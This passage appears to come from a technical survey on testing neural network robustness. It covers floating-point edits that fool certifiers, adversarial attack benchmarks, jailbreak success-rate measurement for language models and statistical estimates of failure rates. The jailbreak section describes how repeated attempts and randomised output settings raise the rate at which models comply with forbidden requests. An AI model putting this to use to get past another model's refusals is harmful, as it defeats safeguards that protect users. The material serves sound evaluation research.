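Murray got a different result when he assumed that an attacker could edit the network. He added 1,000,000 to each unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In real arithmetic the edit has almost no effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1,000,000 are spaced 0.0625 apart, so adding and then subtracting 1,000,000 can turn 0.04 into 0.0625. The edited network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray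 found another image within ε that the network classified differently.

Similar edits produced at least 204 false certificates on the clothing images and at least 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of all the images certified there. The search could have missed others. An engineer who trained the network and controls its files has little reason to worry about ordinary rounding at these values of ε. But an assessor who receives a finished network from a supplier cannot be sure that it is free of such edits, and an accuracy test would not reveal them.

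Murray fixes this by requiring the lead to exceed L × ε plus an allowance for the largest possible rounding error anywhere in the perturbation set. The new certifier rejects every certificate he had shown to be false. Certified accuracy falls only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovers most of the loss. ERAN, the only comparable public tool Murray knew of, makes a much more cautious allowance on graphics processors and certifies almost nothing on four of the five image networks he tried. PyRAT, one of the competition tools, is floating-point sound when run on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

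Murray checked the mathematics behind his method with a theorem prover, but the certifier that produced these results is a separate Python program, which he has not formally verified.

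## Testing robustness with attacks

When a verifier runs out of time on an image, or the network is too large to verify at all, evaluators can attack the network instead. An adversarial attack is a program that searches the perturbation set for a changed input that the network gets wrong. If it finds one, the network is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm the error by running the network on that input. If it finds none, the network may be robust on that image, or the search may have missed an error.

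Both outcomes can occur on the two-input network used to explain interval bounds. At ε = 0.2, an attack that changes only x₁ fails, because the margin stays at 0.3 for every x₁ between 0.3 and 0.7. But lowering x₂ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the margin to −0.1, and the network makes an error. An evaluator who tried only the first attack would count this input as robust at ε = 0.2, although its critical radius is 0.15.

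Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly both before and after a given set of attacks. It is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may cause errors on some of these inputs.

### The bracket around robust accuracy

Together, a verifier and an attack confine the true value to a range:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

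RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, lists lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy for a five-layer CIFAR-10 network from 2020 that its developers trained to be easy to verify. The network labels 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For changes of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm, its certified accuracy (the lower bound) is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack (the upper bound) is 32.64%. The difference is 40 of the 10,000 test images.

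Few networks have such a narrow bracket. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small digit-recognition network with an upper bound of 48%. A slow, precise verifier certified only 22% of the images, partly because it often failed to finish. Running a fast verifier first, and the slow one only on images still undecided, raised the certified accuracy to 36% and cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72.

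Some of the largest recent gains are for changes measured in the Euclidean norm. Many leading verifiers build their bounds for a box around the permitted changes, and the corners of that box are farther from the original image than any permitted change. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 brightness values, the corners are √3,072, or about 55, times as far away as the largest permitted change. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Euclidean limit directly. On a network with 2.47 million parameters, it certified 63.5% of images, while three earlier verifiers had certified between 2.5% and 6%. A crude calculation from Lipschitz constants certified 47.5%, so the very low figures were due more to the verifiers' limitations than to the network.

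The 2025 method works best on networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to five networks that classify digits or CIFAR-10 images and were not trained this way. Certified accuracy on these networks was 17 to 57.5 percentage points higher than with the best earlier methods, and adding branch and bound increased the gains to between 27 and 63.5 points.

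### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A network's accuracy under attack depends on the attack, and for years most researchers chose their own. An attack with badly chosen settings makes a network look more robust than it is. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) noted that more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared and that it was often unclear which proposed defences worked. They set up the RobustBench leaderboard to test all models the same way.

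The test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune. Two follow the slope of the network's scores towards a wrong answer. A third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs.

Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the earlier ones, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Averaging the share of images that withstand each attack can give a higher figure. If one attack breaks images 1 to 20 of a set of 100 and another breaks images 16 to 35, the average is 80%, but only 65% of the images withstand both. According to Croce and colleagues, an earlier benchmark called DEEPSEC drew criticism for reporting such averages.

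RobustBench also fixes the perturbation set. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10, ε is 8/255 in the maximum norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. For ImageNet it is 4/255 in the maximum norm. Developers must publish a paper about their method and share the trained network, which the organisers test themselves. If someone later finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard shows the lower score beside the AutoAttack score and ranks the model by the lower one.

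In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench labelled 73.71% of images correctly under attack at ε = 8/255, and 93.68% of unaltered images. Its developers trained it with 300 million synthetic images. Under attack, a model from 2018 scores 44.04% in the same test, and an ordinary network with no defence scores 0%. The best CIFAR-100 score under attack was 42.66%. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted.

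Even with a shared leaderboard, evaluators can report different figures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calls a model with an AutoAttack score of 75.28% the most robust on CIFAR-10, but a stronger attack has since reduced the model's score to 73.10%, which puts it in second place. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports scores about half a point above the leaderboard's. To save computing time, the paper tests on a quarter of the images with three of AutoAttack's four attacks. It attributes the difference to the smaller sample, which is plausible, since using a random quarter of the images can easily shift a score by almost a point.

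The RobustBench leaderboard excludes models that AutoAttack cannot test reliably: those with zero gradients, those whose answers vary randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. The rule against randomness excludes standard randomised smoothing, even though it comes with a guarantee. RobustBench also doesn't systematically measure certified accuracy, because Croce and colleagues consider attacks a much closer estimate of true robust accuracy for most networks. They caution that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment, where changes to the inputs may not resemble those in the test.

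Bunzel objects that readers can't see how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy. The only undefended CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, so the top model appears to lose just 1.1 points. It loses 5.8 points compared with the best undefended model anywhere, which scores 99.50%. All 98 defended models in this category lose an average of 12.0 points against the best undefended model and 7.6 points against undefended models of the same or a similar design. The comparison with similar designs better isolates the effect of the defence, but a buyer who could choose any model needs the comparison with the best one.

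*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 is unrealistically strong. The attack changes images so much that even simple programs detect nearly all of the altered ones, so it would rarely succeed in practice. But an attacker who knows about the detector can look for changes that fool both it and the classifier, so the detection rate against AutoAttack is only an upper bound on the rate against such an attacker.

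### How adapted attacks broke published defences

Many defences that scored well in their developers' own tests failed when other researchers designed attacks for them. Most of these defences had made errors harder to find without removing them. Suppose a network begins by rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope of the network's output is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to an attack that follows it. The network still makes the same errors, and an attack that does not rely on this slope can find them.

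A defence published by Xiao and colleagues in 2020 had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. Square Attack had done unusually well against the model, so Croce and colleagues ran it from 30 random starting points instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.4%. Four other published defences on RobustBench correctly label between 89% and 94% of unaltered images, but only between 0% and 1.35% of images under attack.

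Developers responded by attacking their own defences before publication, but this helped less than one might expect. Tramèr and colleagues examined defences whose developers had designed attacks specifically for them, and broke many with new attacks. Developers may be poorly placed to find weaknesses in a defence they have just spent months building.

The leaderboard contains more recent examples. In each case below, researchers added a component to an existing robust model and its AutoAttack score rose, but an attack adapted to the new component then brought the score below the original model's.

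| Added component | Images | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Given these figures, there is no longer evidence that the components helped. The figures don't prove that the components made the models worse, though, because every score in the table is an upper bound and an attack might still lower the scores of the original models.

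Evaluators now look for signs that an attack is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. An attack that can use the slope should do at least as well as one that sees only the outputs, such as Square Attack. So AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the slope-based attacks have finished, and RobustBench marks the result as potentially unreliable. Xiao and colleagues' model prompted this rule, because Square Attack had lowered its score by more than 10 points. The rule can miss inflated scores. RobustBench has not marked any of the three MeanSparse entries, although adapted attacks lowered all their scores.

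Evaluators can also reuse changed images that fooled a similar model, as they did for the Neural ODE block, or raise the perturbation limit ε until no model could be robust. At ε = 0.5, every image can be changed into the same grey image, so robust accuracy can't exceed 10% with ten equally common labels. A score of 40% would therefore mean that the attack does not work.

### Attack success rates for language models

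No mathematical norm captures the input changes that matter for a language model. An attacker can rephrase a forbidden request in countless ways, and two versions with almost the same wording may have different meanings. Without a precisely defined set of perturbations, a verifier has no robustness property to prove, so evaluators can rely only on the results of attacks.

Researchers who attack language models usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack gets the forbidden behaviour from the model. An attack that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse is called a jailbreak. A judge, which may be a person or another program, decides whether each answer counts as a success. Two people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. This uncertainty hardly exists for image classifiers, because an altered photograph of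 a car still shows a car and any other label is clearly wrong.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable if both estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and both measure those quantities accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical example. If 65% of patients survive two years on a new drug and 40% survive three years on the old one, the figures don't show which drug is better, however many patients took part.

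### The number of attempts

Success rates often break the first condition because researchers count attempts differently. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the probability that at least one of k = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But this formula applies to a single request. A 1% success rate across many requests, each attempted once, can also occur if the model always complies with 1 request in 100 and never with the rest, in which case repeated attempts don't raise the success rate.

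| Attempts per request | Success rate if every request has a 1% chance | Success rate if 1 request in 100 always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

An evaluator who has measured only the first row cannot calculate the others. The rate for 100 attempts has to come from an experiment with 100 attempts, or at least from repeated attempts on each request.

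The figure of 392 attempts comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B, a language model from Meta, of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. Their method generated 392 answers to each request, under 49 output settings, and a program picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. The older method generated one answer per request. Giving both methods 392 attempts would have been fairer.

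Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests. With a single attempt, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all output settings. With 49 attempts, it rose steadily as the settings made the answers more random. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and a small chance is enough when an attacker has 49 attempts. The greater vulnerability that Huang and colleagues attributed to some settings was mostly an effect of counting the best of many answers.

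Repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts per request. On Llama 2 7B, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests and most succeeded on less than 60%, while sending each request once, unchanged, succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unchanged requests 50 times each, under a setting that makes answers more random, and got at least one success on 83%. The two groups used different judges, so these rates aren't strictly comparable, but a new method that is allowed 50 attempts should have to beat 50 plain repetitions.

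### Target requests and judge errors

Even with equal budgets, a success rate means little if the target requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major providers. They reported a success rate of over 80% for political activities on two OpenAI models, although OpenAI bans such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against the policy and found that one clearly asked for something forbidden, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered nine of the ten might have broken the policy only once, or not at all.

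Judge errors can distort the rate just as badly. If α is the true success rate for single attempts, then on average

measured rate = (share of real violations caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers. If the true attack success rate is 5%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%, and about two-thirds of the recorded successes are false alarms. A model that never complied would still have a measured rate of 10%.

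An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for α. Here, (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) gives the true 5%. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the judge flags 10 of 100 answers that people have confirmed are harmless, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 17%. At 5%, the corrected success rate would be nearly 11%, and at 14% or more it would be zero. Measuring a rare behaviour therefore requires a judge with very few false alarms, or people who check every answer it flags.

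Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that never complies will appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers from the first model, for a measured success rate of 46%. It catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% from the second, for a measured rate of 60%. The first model would appear safer, although the two are equally safe.

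Researchers have observed such uneven errors in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Mazeika and colleagues found lower success rates when models wrote longer answers, and Chouldechova and colleagues think this may be because judges make different errors on long answers. Errors can also depend on the attack method. Some methods add meaningless text to a request, which can make the model write nonsense, and judges sometimes count nonsense as a success. Studies still rarely report a judge's error rates separately for each model.

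### What a result must state

Very different models could have the same attack success rate of 14%. Readers can interpret that rate only if the evaluator also states what the attacker knew, which requests they tried, how many attempts they made at each one and how often the judge is wrong.

The attacker's knowledge includes whether they have the model's weights and whether they know about any filters around the model. In RobustBench's threat model, the attacker knows everything about the image classifier. For a language model, the evaluator should also say whether the attacker developed the attack on the target or on a different model. A low success rate for an attacker who saw only the model's answers is weak evidence that an attacker with the weights would also rarely succeed.

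The attempt budget should include the rule for combining attempts, since "success" may mean that one answer out of 100 was harmful or that a single chosen answer was. It should also include the output settings and the developer's standing instructions to the model. Evaluators should explain how they selected the target requests and which policy a compliant answer would break. They should also report the judge's rates of missed violations and false alarms for each model and each attack method, and the number of answers that people checked.

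A full report might state, "An attacker without access to the weights made 100 attempts on each of 200 requests. The judge flagged at least one answer for each of 28 requests (14%), and experts confirmed a violation for 10 of those (5% of all requests). The experts also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed and found no further violations."

Evaluators should also record every attempt, answer and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the data from earlier ones were not detailed enough to reanalyse. With a complete record, another evaluator can recalculate the success rate for a smaller budget or submit the same answers to a different judge.

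## Estimating how often the model fails

An attack success rate depends on how hard someone tries to make the model fail. Rain, sensor noise and most ordinary users aren't looking for errors. For hazards like these, an evaluator needs the violation probability, which is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution breaks the specification:

p = P(x breaks the specification), where x is drawn from the distribution D

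For a camera, D might be one photograph plus random sensor noise, or the whole mix of scenes a car encounters in a year.

The violation probability can be tiny even when the worst case is as bad as possible. Suppose a pedestrian detector gives the wrong answer on one in ten million noisy versions of an image. A camera that takes 10 images of that scene per second will produce one of these versions about every 278 hours. An attacker who can edit the image needs to find only one of them to make the detector fail on every attack.

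Robust accuracy counts this image as a failure, just as it would if half of the noisy versions fooled the detector. *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* (Downing and Bultan, 2023) compares two perturbation sets with almost the same critical radius, the distance from the original input to the nearest misclassified one, but the second set contains many more misclassified inputs. A yes-or-no verifier rejects both sets, although random noise would cause far more errors in the second.

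### How many samples a claim needs

The simplest way to estimate a violation probability is to draw n inputs from D, run the model on each and divide the number of failures by n. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the true rate is. To place the rate within t of the estimate, with a chance of error of at most α, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/α) ÷ (2t²)

Estimating the failure rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence (t = 0.01, α = 0.05) requires about 18,450 samples. This number, n, does not depend on the model's size or the number of inputs it takes.

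Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible failure rate, so it gives a wider interval than necessary when failures are rare. If 3% of 18,450 samples fail, it places the true rate between 2% and 4%, while the usual bell-curve approximation places it between about 2.75% and 3.25%. Two evaluators could correctly report these different intervals from the same data.

A precision of one percentage point is too coarse for a target of 1 failure in 1,000 or fewer. For such targets, evaluators usually ask how many trials without a failure would be enough to show that the model meets the target. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit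 rises to about 4.7/n.

| Rate to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A model that only just meets its target will probably fail this kind of test. Even a model whose true failure rate is half the target, 5 × 10⁻⁷, has only a 22% chance of no failures in 3 million trials. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs either a model far better than the target or a much longer test that allows some failures.

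The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 10 images per second collects 3 million images in 83 hours of driving, but successive images are almost identical, and the whole set might show only a few dozen pedestrians stepping into the road. So the number of separate encounters is a better count of trials than the number of images.

### Testing on the road

Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in their RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about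 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because an estimate that precise requires data on nearly a hundred deaths.

Fleets have since grown well beyond a hundred cars. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reported 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on the death rate would be 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. At that summer's pace of roughly 10 million miles a month, the total would reach 275 million late in 2026, or sooner if the fleet grows.

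Whether 275 million miles is enough depends on which deaths the evaluator counts. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Counting that death against the driverless fleet raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. An evaluator could reasonably exclude it, but would then need a fatality rate for human drivers that also excludes deaths for which the driver was not responsible.

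Less severe crashes are more common, so the mileage already supports firmer conclusions about them. By Waymo's own analysis, its rate of serious-injury crashes is about 90% below that of human drivers in the same cities. But these miles come from many versions of the software, and a strict evaluator would restart the count with each release. A more lenient one could keep the earlier miles, but would have to argue that the update did not make the car less safe.

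### Breaking a rare failure into common steps

Testers using a simulator or artificial noise can choose which inputs to try, so they can use much smaller samples. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts multilevel splitting to neural networks. This method dates from around 1950 and was developed to calculate how many particles get through a barrier.

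Their program draws, say, 10,000 random inputs and calculates each one's margin, which here means the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. It keeps the 1,000 inputs with the smallest margins and copies them until there are 10,000 again. It then makes repeated random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that raises the margin above the largest of the 1,000 it kept. This produces a new sample from the tenth of all inputs closest to failure. Another round narrows the sample to the closest hundredth, and the program continues until at least a tenth of its current sample fails.

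The estimate is the share kept in each round, multiplied together, times the share of the resulting sample that fails. If six rounds each keep a tenth and 30% of the resulting sample fails, the violation probability is about 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Each time the violation probability falls by a factor of ten, splitting with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 moves for each needs about 10 million more runs of the network, while plain sampling needs ten times as many runs as before. For a violation probability of 10⁻¹², splitting takes roughly 120 million runs, while plain sampling would take 10 trillion to find about ten failures.

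Webb and colleagues compared the two methods on several networks, using changes spread uniformly over the permitted region.

| Network | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detector with 6 inputs | 3 minutes (10 billion samples) | About 3 seconds |
| Digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 units | 20 minutes (5 billion samples) | A few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 classifier with about 2 million parameters | About an hour (5 million samples) | 5 to 15 minutes |

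Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of the collision detector's 500 properties could be violated and that the other 328 could not. Splitting found a violation for all 172, while plain sampling missed 8 of the rarest even with 10 billion samples. Both methods returned zero for the other 328.

The program stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a preset minimum, because it would otherwise run forever if no input violated the property. A result of zero therefore does not prove that there are no violations. The method can also miss a small, isolated group of failures, because every input in a late round is derived from a few inputs kept from the early rounds. Thirty repeated runs gave almost identical estimates, but they could all have missed the same group. Agreement with plain sampling is better evidence, though Webb and colleagues could check it only where failures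 were common enough for plain sampling to find.

Another experiment tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its resistance to changes of up to 0.2 also improved. For changes of up to 0.3, the violation probability started to rise after about 20 passes through the training data. Certified accuracy could not have revealed either trend, because the verifier used in the training ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3.

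Webb and colleagues caution that their method may not suit cases with an effective adversary, who could exploit counterexamples too rare for splitting to find.

### Counting the inputs that fail

If every input in a finite set is equally likely, the violation probability is the number of inputs that fail divided by the size of the set. Testing every input is rarely possible, so counting tools translate the network and the property into a logical formula whose solutions are the failing inputs. A program called a model counter then counts the solutions.

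Exact counting is harder than finding one counterexample, so many tools use approximate counters. These add random yes-or-no constraints to the formula, each removing about half of the solutions. After 20 constraints, about one solution in 1,048,576 remains. If a solver then finds 40 solutions, the original formula had about 42 million. Repeating this with new constraints makes a large error unlikely.

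*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* presents NPAQ, a tool of this kind. The user chooses a tolerance and a confidence level, and NPAQ returns a count that is within the tolerance of the true one with at least that confidence. With a tolerance of 0.5, a true count of 1,500 should produce a result between 1,000 and 2,250, which is the true count divided or multiplied by 1.5. Because the tolerance is relative, the guarantee is equally tight when failures are extremely rare, whereas an error of one percentage point would make a sampled estimate worthless.

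NPAQ works on binarised networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. Its developers tested it on 84 of these networks, with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters, using handwritten digits and census records. The tests produced 1,056 formulas, and NPAQ solved 97.1% of them within the 24-hour limit for each. In one case study, networks trained specially to resist attacks had more failing inputs than ordinary ones.

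*QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) extended counting to decision trees and to neural networks with ordinary weights by first translating each model into a C program. The neural networks had to be very small. In one task, the counters could not handle more than 16 inputs, and no neural network for images was small enough. On a four-layer version of the aircraft collision-avoidance network, counts for eight of nine properties took 14 to 68 minutes each, and the ninth timed out.

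Counting is not always more reliable than sampling. Usman and colleagues also analysed a decision tree for handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by one brightness step. For an image of a 4, the tree's accuracy on the changed images was 99.99% according to the count, but only 63.58% on 10,000 random ones. The sampling error is about one percentage point, so the two figures cannot both be correct for the same set of images. A loose tolerance in an approximate counter could explain the gap.

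*Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Downing, 2023) compares counting with plain enumeration on networks that store numbers at reduced precision and have 20 to 70 internal units. Downing's tool had up to 10 minutes per problem, and enumeration got as much time as the tool had used. The tool did better in over half the cases, either by giving an exact count or by finding more failing inputs. Testing every input would have taken 5.42 hours per problem. Enumeration was competitive in many cases even on these small networks, which suggests that counting is still far from practical for a network that processes camera images.

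### Guaranteed limits on the probability

Sampling and approximate counting leave some chance that the reported interval is wrong. Branch and bound can remove that chance by dividing the input region into pieces and proving that the model is right or wrong throughout some of them. The proven pieces give lower and upper limits on the violation probability, and the gap between those limits depends on the undecided pieces.

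For example, a Boolean verifier reports that the two-input network used to explain interval bounds is not robust at ε = 0.2 around its original input, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3. Suppose both inputs vary uniformly within this perturbation set, where x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The verifier halves the range of x₂, then keeps halving the part it has not decided.

| Cuts so far | Proved right | Proved wrong | Limits on the violation probability |
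|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% to 100% |
| x₂ = 0.3 | 50% | 0% | 0% to 50% |
| x₂ = 0.3 and 0.2 | 75% | 0% | 0% to 25% |
| x₂ = 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The network is wrong on exactly one-eighth of the region. The limits meet after three cuts only because a cut happens to fall on the boundary between right and wrong answers. Usually some undecided pieces remain along the boundary, and the verifier stops when their total probability is small enough.

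PROVEN, a tool from 2019, bounds the network's margin without making cuts. It calculates one linear function that never exceeds the margin and another that never falls below it. With Gaussian noise on the inputs, the value of a linear function is also Gaussian, so the chance that it is positive is easy to calculate. If that chance is 91% for the lower function and 99% for the upper one, the network is right with a probability between 91% and 99%. These bounds show that the network meets a 90% pass mark, but not whether it meets a 95% one.

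*BaB-prob* narrows these limits by splitting the problem into cases according to whether a unit is on or off. Its developers compared it with PROVEN and with PV, the tool from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, which splits the input ranges instead. Each tool had 120 seconds to determine whether a network would keep the desired margin with a probability of at least 95% under small Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of problems each tool settled and its average time. For BaB-prob, it shows the better of two versions.

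| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 hidden layers of 256 units | 23% (0.02 s) | 23% (92 s) | 100% (6 s) |
| Digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 7% (0.05 s) | 7% (112 s) | 57% (65 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 50% (0.05 s) | 43% (68 s) | 100% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers with 32 channels | 3% (0.05 s) | 0% (120 s) | 33% (85 s) |
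| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 10% (0.03 s) | 92% (15 s) | 48% (64 s) |

Splitting the inputs works best when there are only five of them, but an image has hundreds or thousands. PROVEN's figures come from a reimplementation by BaB-prob's developers, because the original code isn't public.

BaB-prob's guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory, because the program estimates the probability of each piece by sampling. Calculating it exactly would take too long. The developers report a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems, but the limits are still statistical, like those from plain sampling.

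*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps guaranteed limits on the failure probability by dividing the input space only into boxes, whose probability under Gaussian noise can be calculated with a formula. The program uses random samples to find roughly where right answers turn into wrong ones and places its cuts there, which leaves large boxes elsewhere. A conventional verifier then checks each box.

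Li and colleagues tested nine collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 units. On the first network, their method proved in 47 seconds that the probability of a safe answer is at least 98.47%. ProbStar, an earlier tool, took 316 seconds to place that probability between 93.37% and 99.72%, and simple branch and bound had not finished after two hours. Across all nine networks, the new method's upper and lower limits were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart, compared with 4.6 to 12.0 for ProbStar. Li and colleagues had tuned their settings on the first network, so the result there may overstate the method's performance.

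Results were worse on rocket-landing controllers, which have nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units. The method took 13 to 34 seconds, and the gaps between its lower and upper bounds on the probability that a controller is safe ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. These gaps were still narrower than ProbStar's, but a gap of 65 points is too wide to be much use to an engineer.

Even the best of these limits is loose for a safety target. For the first collision-avoidance network, the guaranteed upper limit on the violation probability is 1.5%. A network of that size can quickly process 3 million random samples, and if none failed, the upper limit would be 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. The guaranteed limit doesn't carry that 5% chance of error, but it is about 15,000 times higher. For most purposes, the statistical limit would be more useful.

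### Certificates for language models

Nobody can yet calculate guaranteed limits of this kind for language models, so the available certificates rely on sampling. The evaluator defines a distribution of prompts, draws some at random, judges each answer and calculates a confidence interval for the failure probability. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which doesn't rely on a normal approximation and so works when failures are rare. This method works for models of any size and doesn't require access to their weights.

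Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, used this method to measure bias between demographic groups. They added a random prefix to a set of prompts that differ only in the group mentioned. The prefix was a random sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads), a mixture of known jailbreaks, or a slightly altered jailbreak. Each certificate bounds the probability that the model's answers show no bias for one set of prompts and one distribution of prefixes. It does not cover other prompts, or prefixes that the distribution cannot produce.

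*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025) extends the approach to conversations. The evaluator links questions with similar meanings in a network and generates conversations by moving from one question to the next at random. For the worst model, the lower limit on the probability of a catastrophic answer reached 70%. This is strong evidence that random steps often produce harmful answers, even without a carefully designed attack.

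Establishing a low upper limit on the rate of harmful answers takes a large sample. If none of 50 answers is harmful, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%. If none of 250 is harmful, it runs from 0% to 1.5%. At a rate of 1.5%, a service that receives 100 million requests a day would produce 1.5 million harmful answers daily. Showing a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ would take about 3 million answers with none judged harmful, and the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be far below one in a million.

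Some researchers are looking for ways to estimate rarer failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small language models produce a particular rare token when prompts come from a precisely defined distribution. Searching for prompts that make the token likely, then correcting for the bias this introduces, worked better than plain sampling. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability of a bad answer for each prompt in a small sample. They used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability among up to a thousand times as many prompts. Developers can use such a forecast as a warning before release, but it isn't a guarantee because it assumes that the trend in the sample continues.

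### When the assumed distribution is wrong

The main objection to violation probabilities is that their accuracy depends on the assumed distribution. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 0.01% of pedestrians by day and 1% at night. If 5% of the test encounters happen at night, its overall miss rate is 0.06%. In a city where 40% happen at night, the same detector misses 0.41%, nearly seven times as many. Adding test samples from the original mix would give a more precise estimate of the 0.06% rate, but would not correct it for the city.

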